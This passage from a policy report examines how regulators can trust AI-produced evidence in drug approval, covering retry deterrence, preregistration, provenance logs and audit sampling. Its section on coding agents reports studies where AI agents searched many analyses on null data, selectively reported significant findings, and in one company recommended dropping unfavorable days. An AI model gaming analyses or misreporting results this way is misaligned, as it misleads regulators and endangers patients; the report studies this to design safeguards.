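The same five runs would be very informative if the applicant reported them all. With independent errors, five passes would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5^5, or about 77,000, in favor of safety. One pass and four failures would be about 11,000 times as likely from an unsafe product as from a safe one. If the applicant reported only the pass, the regulator would see mild evidence of safety and miss the strong evidence that the product is unsafe.

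### The cost-to-profit rule

Would a company bother to submit a product that it knows to be useless? Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, treats this as a bet. The company pays for a trial, and if the product passes by luck, it collects the profit from approval. The bet loses money on average if

false-approval rate < cost of the evidence / profit from approval

where the false-approval rate is the share of useless products that the regulator would approve.

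*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a useless drug loses its maker $5 million on average, so only makers of effective drugs run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, a useless drug earns its maker $40 million on average, so makers of useless drugs run the trial too. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will then be useless, even though the trial is just as accurate as before.

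The rule is hard on cheap evidence. These are the highest false-approval rates at which a useless product still doesn't pay:

| Evidence | Approval worth $100 million | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million trial | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $1 million simulation | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A regulator that accepts the simulation in place of the trial has to make a useless product one-fiftieth as likely to pass to keep the same deterrent. The company would also struggle to prove that its simulation is that strict. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of useless products pass, it would need to test about 3,000 of them without any passing.

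The cost of trials has helped deter bad applicants. Tetenov calculates that a false-approval rate of about 15% would be low enough to deter them at the cost of an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, so the customary 5% is stricter than deterrence requires. Bates and colleagues estimate that requiring two successful trials, at a total cost of $50 million, deters applications for a useless drug that would be worth $10 billion if approved, but not for one worth $100 billion. If success in either trial were enough, the maker of the $10 billion drug would make an average profit of $444 million.

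A regulator could instead require applicants to forfeit money when their products fail. If 5% of useless products pass a $1 million simulation and approval is worth $1 billion, the forfeit would have to be about $52 million to make testing a useless product unprofitable. Many small companies with good drugs could not afford that, though large companies could.

The rule also shows why cheap retries are dangerous. If every retry costs as much as the first attempt, the maker of a useless product gains nothing by retrying. With a 5% chance of passing, it needs 20 trials on average, which at $50 million each use up the whole $1 billion. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach the same conclusion more generally in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. No correction for multiple tests is necessary if costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, but a full correction is appropriate if all the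 costs are fixed.

AI models are much closer to the second case. Suppose the simulation costs $1 million to build and each further variation costs $1.68, roughly what Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) paid for one AI-written statistical analysis in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. If a useless product has a 0.1% chance of passing each time, 693 independent variations would cost less than $1,200 and give it an even chance of passing at least once. At $1,000 per variation, they would cost about $700,000, still very little for an even chance at $1 billion.

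Applicants can also gain by choosing when to stop collecting data. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show that a regulator can allow this if it bases the reward on a suitable running score, called an e-process. The score starts at 1, and for a bad product its average must never exceed 1, whenever the company stops. Multiplied likelihood ratios have this property. In the test above, a pass multiplies the score by 9.5 and a failure divides it by 18, so an unsafe product's score after one test averages

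0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 1/18 = 1

However long the company keeps testing, an unsafe product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. With $1 billion at stake, evidence that costs $50 million would need a score of 20, which takes two passes in a row, and evidence that costs $1 million would need a score of 1,000, which takes four. The score must include every test, so it doesn't protect against a company hiding some of them.

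These models rest on the strong assumptions that the applicant knows whether its product works, cares only about average profit, and can't secretly affect the result. Bates and colleagues state the last assumption openly, and it is the one that fails here, because trying several models in private secretly affects the result. Regulators can still use the rule, but only with the false-approval rate for the whole search, which is 41% rather than 10% in the five-version example.

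The other assumptions matter less. Many companies sincerely believe in products that don't work, and no deterrent will stop them from applying. Companies that dislike risk will be even quicker to avoid applications that are likely to lose money, but some with good products may not apply either. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also assumes that the regulator knows the costs and profits, but profits are so hard to forecast that nobody should set a pass mark directly from the formula. However, the factor of fifty between the trial and the simulation is the same whatever the profit.

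If the company still runs the trial and adds the simulation, the total cost hardly changes and the trial still deters. The problem arises when AI evidence replaces something expensive, which is also when its model impact would be rated high under M15.

### What sponsorship did to drug trials

Drug trials show how much an applicant's interests can affect results even without AI. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. The usual checks for bias did not explain this, and the sponsored studies did better than the others on one of them, blinding. There was too little evidence on harms to show a difference either way.

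Companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, which would explain some of the difference. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controls for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor.

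Most of that effect arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in the trials' doses, lengths or patients explained little of the effect, although sponsors could have differed in ways the data didn't record.

A drug regulator has some protection against this kind of selection. Companies must notify the FDA before they test a new drug in people in the United States, so the agency can ask about a trial that never reached a journal. A company doesn't have to notify the agency before running a model on its own computers, so a reviewer of AI evidence, much like a reader of journals, may not know about results that went unreported.

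### AI agents that search for a result

Companies now also use coding agents to do the searching. These are AI systems that write and run their own analysis code, look at the results and decide what to try next. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single analysis fixed in advance would be statistically significant about 5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the worst of the four 98%.

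The agents did not reliably restrain themselves. Some corrected their results for multiple tests, but they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data, so the correction didn't work. On real survey data about immigration, one agent explicitly tried to limit its search and was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant. Another agent, on a different dataset, kept to the same analysis regardless of the results.

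An agent can produce a striking result without being asked for one. Miao and colleagues used a short paragraph to give each agent one of two opposing beliefs, such as that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over successive rounds. The groups reached opposing conclusions even on data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any real connection between the variables.

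Reviewers rarely objected. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and 31 of 40 reports passed with most of their assigned human experts. The AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as one in a published paper, and nothing about the other 99 analyses. A drug reviewer who reads only the final analysis would probably do no better.

Reading the agent's whole transcript catches some of the bias that its instructions introduce, but not enough. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had an AI auditor read the transcripts of nearly 5,000 analyses. It rejected 57% of those by agents encouraged to hunt for support for the hypothesis, and 23% of those by neutral agents. Because of the agents' instructions, the share of passing analyses that supported the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points,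 depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical instructions and the most eager ones.

Bertran and colleagues found that a belief without any encouragement to search made only a modest difference, while Miao and colleagues found a clear difference. This may be because the agents in the Miao study had to go through ten rounds of modeling, which gave a small preference time to strengthen. A company that wants to limit the problem could therefore allow its agents fewer rounds, in addition to giving them neutral instructions.

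These experiments used social, health and business data, not applications to a regulator, but people do make such requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff used an agent to analyze product experiments. Some asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping unfavorable days. Before the company had the agent, such a search took an analyst hours, which limited how often anyone tried it.

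Unlike a human analyst, an AI agent can be reset and run again, which also offers a way to correct for selective reporting. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on parts of the data and measure how much more likely it is to choose its reported analysis when the result looks good. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect) by that ratio corrects for the selection. With a ratio of 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

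A regulator could ask an applicant to hand over its agent and instructions for such a replay. But the method assumes that the instructions were fixed before anyone looked at the data. If an employee rewrote them five times until the answer improved, replaying the final version would not reveal the earlier ones.

### The case for AI that the applicant built

A company that trained its own toxicity model can tell the reviewer which chemicals it left out and which versions failed and why, and it can hand over the weights and the data. If the reviewer can't get this information, the company either kept poor records or chose to withhold it. An applicant that uses a vendor's general-purpose model may not know whether the test cases were in the model's training data, and the vendor may refuse to tell either the applicant or the regulator. If the vendor retires the model, nobody can repeat the analysis.

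A company that sells a harmful drug may also have to withdraw it and pay the people it injured. If this cost the maker of an unsafe drug $750 million on average, approval would be worth $250 million instead of $1 billion. The highest false-approval rate that still deters such companies from applying with a $1 million simulation would then rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. That limit is easier to meet, but still far stricter than the 5% that would be enough for a $50 million trial without any liability.

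Liability also works only if someone can trace the harm to the drug. Patients and doctors would notice a rare and dramatic reaction, but might never notice a slight increase in heart attacks among people who were likely to have them anyway. A useless but harmless drug creates little liability. Reputation mainly restrains companies that expect to return with other products. A start-up with one drug and a year's money left has much less reason to protect its standing with the FDA.

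### Ownership, control or secrecy?

Changing one condition at a time in the example of the five runs shows which conditions weaken the evidence. If the applicant builds the model but gives one frozen version to an outside laboratory, which runs it once and reports the result whatever it is, 10% of unsafe products pass and the likelihood ratio is 9.5, so the applicant's ownership of the model does not by itself weaken the evidence.

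If the applicant instead licenses five models from five vendors, runs them all and reports the best result, 41% of unsafe products pass, the same share as with five models of its own. Even with one licensed model, the applicant can make many attempts by changing the prompt and settings. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) ran language models under 11 combinations of prompts and settings on questions with known answers. One task was to find AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. Some combinations still labeled enough of these reviews as AI-written to support a false finding.

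If the applicant controls everything but reports all five runs, the reviewer can calculate how strong the evidence is from all of them together. The applicant could still have picked easy test cases, but a reviewer who can see the cases can object to them. A vendor's secrecy about its training data makes the 95% and 10% figures doubtful, but it doesn't favor this applicant's product unless the applicant could compare vendors before choosing one.

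The main problem is therefore that the applicant decides which runs to make and the regulator doesn't know about the rest. This is easier for an applicant that built the AI, because it can create new versions at will, while a customer can try only what vendors sell and the settings they expose. Drug trials offer slight support for looking beyond who does the work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the most cited trials with industry funding, the results favored the sponsor in 93% of those that only company staff analyzed and in 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

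An applicant could easily avoid a rule that applied only to AI it built, by setting up a friendly vendor or by licensing a general-purpose model and training it further. Regulators would do better to ask whether the applicant could have run the model on its product, or on the test cases, before committing to the model. The answer will nearly always be yes for a model it built, and often yes for one it bought. If the model risk is high, the need for outside testing should depend on that answer rather than on who built the model.

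### Registering the test in advance

Advance registration limits hidden choice by making the company commit before it sees the result. The company deposits a dated plan with the regulator or a public registry. For AI evidence, the plan should identify three things precisely:

- The model, including its version, its settings and a digital fingerprint of its files, which would change if anyone altered them.
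- The analysis, including the data, the code, the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the grounds for excluding a case.
- The pass mark, meaning the result that would count as success and the one that would count as failure.

Regulators can easily overlook the rule for deciding whether a result counts as a pass. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told agents to look for support for a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed one agent's estimates but did change its verdicts. The agent left the rule for reaching a verdict out of 12 of its 20 plans, and it declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of those 12. Under neutral instructions, it left the rule out of 9 plans and declared the hypothesis supported in only 2 of them.

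Registration seems to have worked in drug trials. Decker and Ottaviani, in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined results from trials that companies ran before approval. Among unregistered trials, the number of results jumps just past the threshold for statistical significance, a sign that someone searched for or selected significant results. Registered trials show no such jump, and the difference remains after accounting for the sponsor. Oostrom also found a smaller sponsorship effect among registered trials. Neither comparison is an experiment, so registration may not explain the differences. More careful researchers may be more likely to register, and other rules changed in the same years.

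The plan and report in the FDA's draft already cover most of the paperwork, so the agency would only need to ask for a dated copy of the plan, with the model's fingerprint and the pass mark, before the applicant runs the model on the product. An applicant that later found a genuine bug could correct it if it submitted the results from before and after.

In an ordinary trial, the patients' results don't exist yet when the company writes its plan, but a company can run a model privately at any time, find a version that passes and then register that version. Regulators can't tell from the registered plan whether this happened. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the analysis for the next suitable language model that anyone releases, because nobody can tune prompts to a model that doesn't exist. In their tests on 20 models, about 73% of the manipulated analyses stopped working on the next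 model, as did six of seven in a trial that they registered themselves.

That solution suits bought models but not a company that builds its own, because the company also decides what its next model will be. Such a company needs to test its model on data that don't exist yet, as Drug A's maker does when it deposits its predictions before each participant receives a dose. For a toxicity model, an outside laboratory could choose new chemicals, then test them after the company has registered its predictions.

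A company could also register five plans and submit only the one that succeeded. The regulator can prevent this by listing all the plans under the product's name and requiring a result for each, including those the company abandoned. But registration doesn't fix a poor test. A model trained on mouse tests that miss nickel allergy will miss it too, however early the company registers the model.

Registration also doesn't help if the company used the model to choose the product. Suppose it uses the model to screen 1,000 candidate molecules, half of them safe, and 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones pass. It continues with the 525 that pass, of which 475, or 90%, are safe. Every drug it later submits will pass the same model again, safe or not, so the second pass adds no evidence. A reviewer who knows that 90% of this company's drugs are safe and counts the second pass as new evidence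 would wrongly conclude that the drug is 99% likely to be safe. The FDA's draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so the agency may never learn that the company used the model this way. Applicants should have to say whether they used the model, or a closely related one, to select the product.

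## Provenance records for AI evidence

A regulator who sees only finished results can also miss fabrication, as American agencies learned in the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was then the country's largest private testing laboratory and ran about 22,000 toxicology studies. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) describes its two-year rat studies of PCBs, industrial chemicals that Monsanto sold. A laboratory assistant testified that nobody had weighed the rats at some of the required intervals, and that his supervisor, Paul Wright, made up numbers to fill the gaps. Staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. When IBT's draft report called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

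The reports looked rigorous, and the FDA began to scrutinize IBT only in 1976, after noticing inconsistent data in one study. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago found Wright and two others guilty of fraud. By then Wright had returned to Monsanto, where he had worked before joining IBT. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

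A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which took effect in June 1979. Four of their requirements would have made IBT's methods much harder to hide:

- A named study director is responsible for the whole study, including the final report.
- A quality assurance unit, separate from the people who run the study, inspects the work. It also keeps a list of all the laboratory's studies, indexed by test substance. When one early PCB study disappointed Monsanto, the company had IBT repeat some of the work with new samples, and such a list would show an inspector both attempts.
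- Staff record data promptly, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and add a reason, a date and a signature.
- The laboratory keeps its raw data and opens them to FDA inspectors, who can look for the original entry behind any number in the report.

The FDA still enforces these rules. RAPS's *FDA warning letters raise concerns about CGMP, GLP violations* reports a recent warning to a research laboratory whose final report did not adequately describe what happened to its animals. But GLP covers experiments on living things or parts of them, such as cells, so a computer-only toxicity prediction seems to fall outside it. As companies replace animal studies with such predictions, less of their safety evidence will come with GLP records, unless regulators ask for comparable records for the predictions.

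### What an AI record should hold

Two drafts come closest to an equivalent. Step 4 of the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI lists what an applicant should describe about its model. The other draft is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the European Union's rules on drug manufacturing. PIC/S, through which national drug inspectorates cooperate, consulted on it with the European Commission. The table compares both drafts with what a full record would need.

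| Item in the record | Failure it can expose | FDA draft | PIC/S draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and exclusions | Use on sites or patients missing from the training data; removal of awkward cases | Yes | Yes, with every exclusion justified |
| Labels, and who assigned them | Wrong "right answers" | Yes | Yes, with checks such as several independent experts |
| Split into training and test sets | Data leakage | Yes, including any overlap | Yes, with a log of who opened the test data |
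| Model version and fingerprint | A model changed after its test | Version tracking, no fingerprint | Measures to detect unauthorized changes |
| Prompts and settings | Wording adjusted until the answer was favorable | Training settings, no prompts | No prompts, as generative AI is excluded from critical uses |
| Every run, including discarded ones | A search for the best result | No | Only how often the test data were used |
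| Tools called | A wrong file or database, or an invented source | No | No |
| Human edits and reviews | A conclusion rewritten afterward; approval without checking | Deviations from the plan | Records of human review where the company tested the model less |

A simple list of data sources can prevent a serious error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that built an AI to rate the risk of manufacturing problems. The company trained it on data from a site that made sterile products, but also used it at a packaging site. When the AI didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the problem low or medium risk, even though some of those problems were high-risk. The quality team approved every rating because each looked reasonable by itself. The pattern emerged only when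 someone compared several months of ratings by site.

A record of the training sites would have shown the gap before the AI rated any problems at this site. Under Annex 22, the company would also record which features of the test data contributed to each decision. A reviewer who saw how much the ratings depended on the word "sterile" could have guessed that the AI would misrate problems at a site where nobody uses that word.

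How test data were labelled matters as much as where they came from. Suppose 50 people in the test set for Drug A, the FDA's hypothetical medicine with a life-threatening reaction, had the reaction. One hospital recorded it only in patients who needed treatment, and so missed 10 cases. The AI catches 36 of the 40 recorded cases, and the company reports a sensitivity of 90%. If the AI missed the other 10 as well, its true sensitivity is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Regulators could not discover this by analysing the test results, but they might from a note on how each hospital defined a reaction.

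Annex 22 is stricter about test data than the FDA's draft is. The model's developers must never have had access to the data, no copies may exist outside a controlled store, and the company must record when and how many times it used them. If a company is too small to separate the staff who have access to test data from those who train the model, anyone who may have seen the data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The company must also keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects they came from. The maker of Drug B, whose AI checks how full its vials are, would have to keep the test vials.

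Recording each use of the test data gives a reviewer part of the missing history, since a company that tested once deserves more trust than one that tested twenty times. But a company could use its test set once, then run twenty variants of the model on its new drug and submit the most reassuring prediction. The FDA should therefore ask for the number of runs on the product as well as the number of uses of the test data. Both counts take almost no effort to keep if the software records them automatically.

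Annex 22 is not yet in force. Bhandari writes that the 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft in early November 2026. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft would bar generative AI, and any other model that can give different answers to the same input, from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many of those consulted wanted to allow such models and that the EMA is reconsidering the ban. If the EMA lifts it, it will have to add prompts, settings and repeated runs to the required records, because the current draft is written for models that always give the same answer to the same input.

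The annex also applies only to manufacturing. The June minutes list planned European guidance on AI in clinical development and in monitoring side effects, but whether to include laboratory and animal safety studies was still under discussion. GLP was written for those studies, and computer predictions are beginning to replace them.

### What an applicant can know about a general-purpose model

Suppose Drug A's company takes a vendor's language model, trains it further on records from its earlier trials, and uses it to read the notes of new participants. The company can document everything it did itself, including its training examples, its prompts and settings, the time of each request, the version name it received, and every answer.

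A company that uses a vendor's model usually can't identify the model's original training data, which the FDA's draft guidance asks for. Nor can it usually rule out that the model had already seen the company's test cases, perhaps in a published article about earlier trials. It may also be unable to tell whether the vendor has added hidden instructions or changed the software around the model without changing the version name.

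A model whose weights anyone can download solves part of this problem. The company can fingerprint the files, keep a copy and rerun the analysis ten years later, whatever happens to the developer. But most developers of such models don't publish a full list of their training data either.

The record should therefore mark each fact about the model as checked by the applicant, stated by the vendor, or unknown. A reviewer can then see which gaps matter and ask for a test that does not depend on the missing facts. For example, if nobody knows whether the original training data included the test cases, the applicant can test the model on patients treated after the vendor released it. Before committing to a vendor, an applicant can also negotiate for notice of every change and access to the old version until the regulator has decided.

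Annex 22 requires manufacturers to have the documentation available and review it, even if a supplier trained and tested the model. This rule is sensible for high-risk uses. It gives vendors a commercial reason to disclose more, because a customer that can't get the documents can't use the model.

### Records of agents that take many steps

A record of inputs and outputs is usually enough for a model that turns one image into one score. An AI agent may search several databases, write code, run it, discard the result and try again before it reports anything. If an agent takes 40 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error that nothing later corrects, the chance of at least one error is

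1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

and the final report may read equally well either way.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to validate such agents in drug development. The group, mainly from AstraZeneca, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the trial contractor IQVIA, compared existing regulations and standards. They found that many mention audit trails but few explain how to reconstruct what an agent did between the request and the answer. VITAL therefore calls for validating the agent's whole path as well as its output.

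One of their examples is an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrollment. If the handover between them leaves out each hospital's current capacity, the ranking will be misleading even though both components worked. A reviewer who sees only the ranking could reject an absurd one but would probably not notice the omission.

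For each run, the group would log at least the following:

- who or what started it, the task and the system's instructions
- the sources the agent retrieved and its intermediate plans
- every tool call, with its parameters and output
- errors, retries and any safeguards that were triggered
- the versions of the model and the agent
- the final output, what human reviewers did with it, and any action that followed

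Discarded attempts would appear in this log as retries or as separate runs. The tool calls and their raw outputs are probably the most reliable part of the log because they record what the agent did, such as running a database query. An agent's written plan is itself AI output and may not match how the agent reached its answer.

VITAL supplements the logs with a short decision record in which the company states what it has approved, the claims the approval depends on, and the evidence that decided it. The company must also list failed tests, contradictory findings and disagreements among experts, and explain how they affected the decision. A regulator has no time to read thousands of pages of logs, but could use this record to check whether the company dealt openly with its worst results.

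The framework's risk score is less convincing. The company rates the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiplies by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how opaque it is, and how much it could affect patients. An agent that recommends ways to rescue slow enrollment scores 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7, which counts as high risk. If the company concluded that its logs made the agent fully transparent, the opacity factor would fall to 1 and the score to 9.4, which counts as moderate. A good log does make errors easier to find, but the company would be judging the quality of its own log while benefiting from a lower score.

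Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers illustrative. When they tried a set of smaller factors, three of their four examples dropped to a lower risk category. They have not yet tested how well VITAL works, but they plan a 12-to-18-month study of three to five systems. It would measure what share of a preset list of failures VITAL detects and whether different assessors give the same system the same risk rating. The list of what to log doesn't depend on the score, so regulators could adopt the list now.

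### When nobody checked the AI's text

In April 2026, the FDA sent a small Michigan drugmaker a warning letter, published as *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The owner had told inspectors that she used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records that would comply with FDA rules. Those rules require companies to validate their manufacturing process before selling products, which this company had not done. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the company replied that it didn't know of the requirement because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

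DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls this the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting manufacturing rules. The company had problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors also found insects, dirt and leaves in the manufacturing areas, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The company has since stopped making drugs.

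A provenance record would have shown an inspector, or a careful owner, that no qualified person had reviewed the documents. The prompts would also have shown whether anyone had asked what the law requires before a first sale. But a reader would have to know about that requirement to notice that the question was missing. In response, the FDA said that a company using AI to write such documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, which takes someone who knows the rules.

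Invented references are easier to catch. In May 2025, a White House commission published a report on children's health that cited several studies that didn't exist, and some of its links contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. Later that year, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that included made-up academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work.

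If the record links each reference to the document that the AI or a person opened, a program can find every invented study in seconds, because an invented study has no linked document. A real study that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. The record would show that the AI opened it, but someone still has to read the study to check the claim.

### What a record can't prove

A complete record can show which data and steps produced a result, but not that the data were true. If an employee asked a language model to invent 200 patients and saved them as a spreadsheet, the company could still log every later step perfectly. European regulators are aware of this danger. Citeline's *AI Complexity Not A ‘Free Pass’ To Dodge Regulatory Standards, EMA Warns* reports that workshop participants were told companies must show their data have "not been synthetically generated or completely made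 up". The record therefore has to lead back to something the applicant didn't create, such as a hospital's own files, or at least to something an inspector can examine, such as a stored biopsy slide.

Applicants can also alter logs they hold. RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks* describes a maker of nonprescription drugs that submitted falsified logbooks to the agency. Electronic logs can be even easier to rewrite, because a changed file may show no trace of the original.

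Burugupalli and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs for higher-risk agents. Usually, each entry in such a log includes the digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service every evening, the recalculated fingerprints would not match the timestamped ones. The service cannot read the log, because nobody can reconstruct a log from its fingerprint.

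This protects only what the company logged. An employee who tries twenty prompts on a personal account leaves no gap in the official log. If the model belongs to a vendor, the regulator can compare the log with the vendor's bills. Five runs on the notes of 1,000 participants should produce about 5,000 requests, so the company would need to explain a bill for 60,000. The company's bills wouldn't show requests from employees' personal accounts either, but a company would find it hard to run a large search that way without someone revealing it.

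If the applicant runs the model on its own computers, there is no provider's bill to check against the reported number of runs. The applicant could instead run the model on a machine that an outside party controls and logs. If it won't, the regulator should treat the number of runs as unknown and rely on tests with data created after the model was frozen.

Companies will object that full records would expose trade secrets, and this concern is partly justified because a log of failed versions could save a competitor years of work. Burugupalli and colleagues themselves withhold their source code and proprietary data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check how their two real systems behaved. Disclosing records to a regulator is less risky, because drug companies already give the FDA confidential formulas and manufacturing methods, and the law restricts what the agency may publish.

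A sealed deposit would reduce the risk further. The applicant would leave the model, the code, the test data and the complete log with an outside custodian, and submit only a summary and the fingerprints. The regulator could open the deposit if it had questions about the summary, or years later if patients were harmed. The custodian's copy would also survive if the company went bankrupt or the vendor retired the model. A deposit makes most sense for high-risk models like Drug A's, while a short record kept at the factory should be enough for Drug B's camera.

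## Auditing AI outputs and correcting for their errors

Even with an honest and complete log, a regulator can't tell how often the AI was wrong unless someone compares its outputs with the right answers. Companies use AI largely because expert review of every record costs too much, so the experts who check the AI can usually review only a sample.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a company has an AI sort 20,000 reports of side effects into "serious" and "not serious". The auditor first writes down what counts as an error. If the AI marked a report "not serious" although the patient died, it was clearly wrong, but whether one night under observation is serious depends on the definition. A company that decides such cases after seeing the AI's answers can decide them all in the AI's favor. The auditor should also count missed serious reports and false alarms separately, because a missed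 report can hide a danger, while a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

The auditor then draws a random sample from all 20,000 reports, because the 300 easiest to retrieve might all come from one country, or from hospitals that write unusually clear reports.

Experts label the sampled reports without seeing the AI's answers, because even experienced radiologists tend to go along with a machine's wrong suggestion. Ideally, two experts label each report and a third settles disagreements, as in liver trials. The experts' mistakes limit what the audit can measure. If their final labels are wrong 2% of the time, even a perfect AI will seem wrong on about 2% of the reports.

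Finally, the auditor estimates the error rate. Suppose the experts find no errors in 300 reports. By the same calculation as for Drug B's vials, the chance of such a clean sample at a true error rate of 1% is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

and at higher error rates it is smaller still. A clean sample therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it leaves room for about 200 wrong answers among the 20,000 reports. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of this limit.) If the experts find one error, the limit rises to 1.6%, or about 315 reports, and if they find three, to 2.6%, or about 510. To bring it down to 0.1%, or 20 reports, they would have to label about 2,800 reports without finding an error.

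### Looking for rare, severe errors

Misclassifying 20 of 20,000 reports may be tolerable if the reports describe rashes, but not if they describe deaths. If the AI has marked 20 deaths as "not serious", a random sample of 300 of the 20,000 reports has about a 74% chance of containing none of them.

The auditor should therefore also search where severe errors are likely, for example among "not serious" reports that contain words such as "died" or "intensive care", or that a second AI classified differently. Suppose this search finds 1,000 reports, including 16 of the 20 misfiled deaths. A sample of 300 of these reports would contain about five of the deaths on average, and would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

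The auditor can't treat the targeted sample as typical of the whole file. Five errors in 300 targeted reports suggest about 17 among the 1,000 that the search picked out, but they can't be used to estimate the number in the other 19,000. Even if a random sample of 300 from those 19,000 contained no errors, there could still be about 190 among them. The audit needs both the targeted sample, to find severe errors, and the random sample, to put an upper limit on how many the search missed.

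An AI can choose which reports experts label, directing them to the most doubtful ones, but this approach can be unreliable for rare events. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a method of this kind, reports that when events were rare and labels were limited, the confidence intervals on one dataset contained the true value far less often than they should have.

The auditor can also test the AI on known cases, because a random sample would have to be very large to contain 100 reports of deaths. If the AI correctly marks 96 of 100 such reports as serious, and its developers had never seen them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to deaths is about 90% to 99%.

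### Who draws the sample and keeps the labels

An applicant that built the AI can distort an audit without falsifying any labels. If the AI's error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the applicant draws ten such samples and reports only the best one, the chance that it can report an error-free sample rises to about 40%. The applicant could also correct the errors that the experts find and then present the sample as error-free. If the AI made 400 errors and a sample of 300 reports contained six of them, correcting those six would leave 394 in the file.

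Regulators can prevent most of this by fixing the order of events. The applicant first locks the AI's answers for all 20,000 reports and deposits a digital fingerprint of the file. The regulator or an outside auditor chooses the sample only after that. The regulator doesn't need to hold any patient records. It can send the applicant a random number, and a program both sides agreed on beforehand turns that number into a list of 300 reports.

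Experts whom the applicant neither employs nor selects then label those reports, and the outside auditor withholds the labels from the applicant until the comparison is complete. The applicant should see the errors afterward because they can help it improve the AI, but the improved version needs to be tested on a new sample.

This would be too much for the camera that checks how full Drug B's vials are. The factory's own quality unit could draw the sample, as long as it doesn't report to the team that runs the camera.

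### Correcting an average with a few hundred labels

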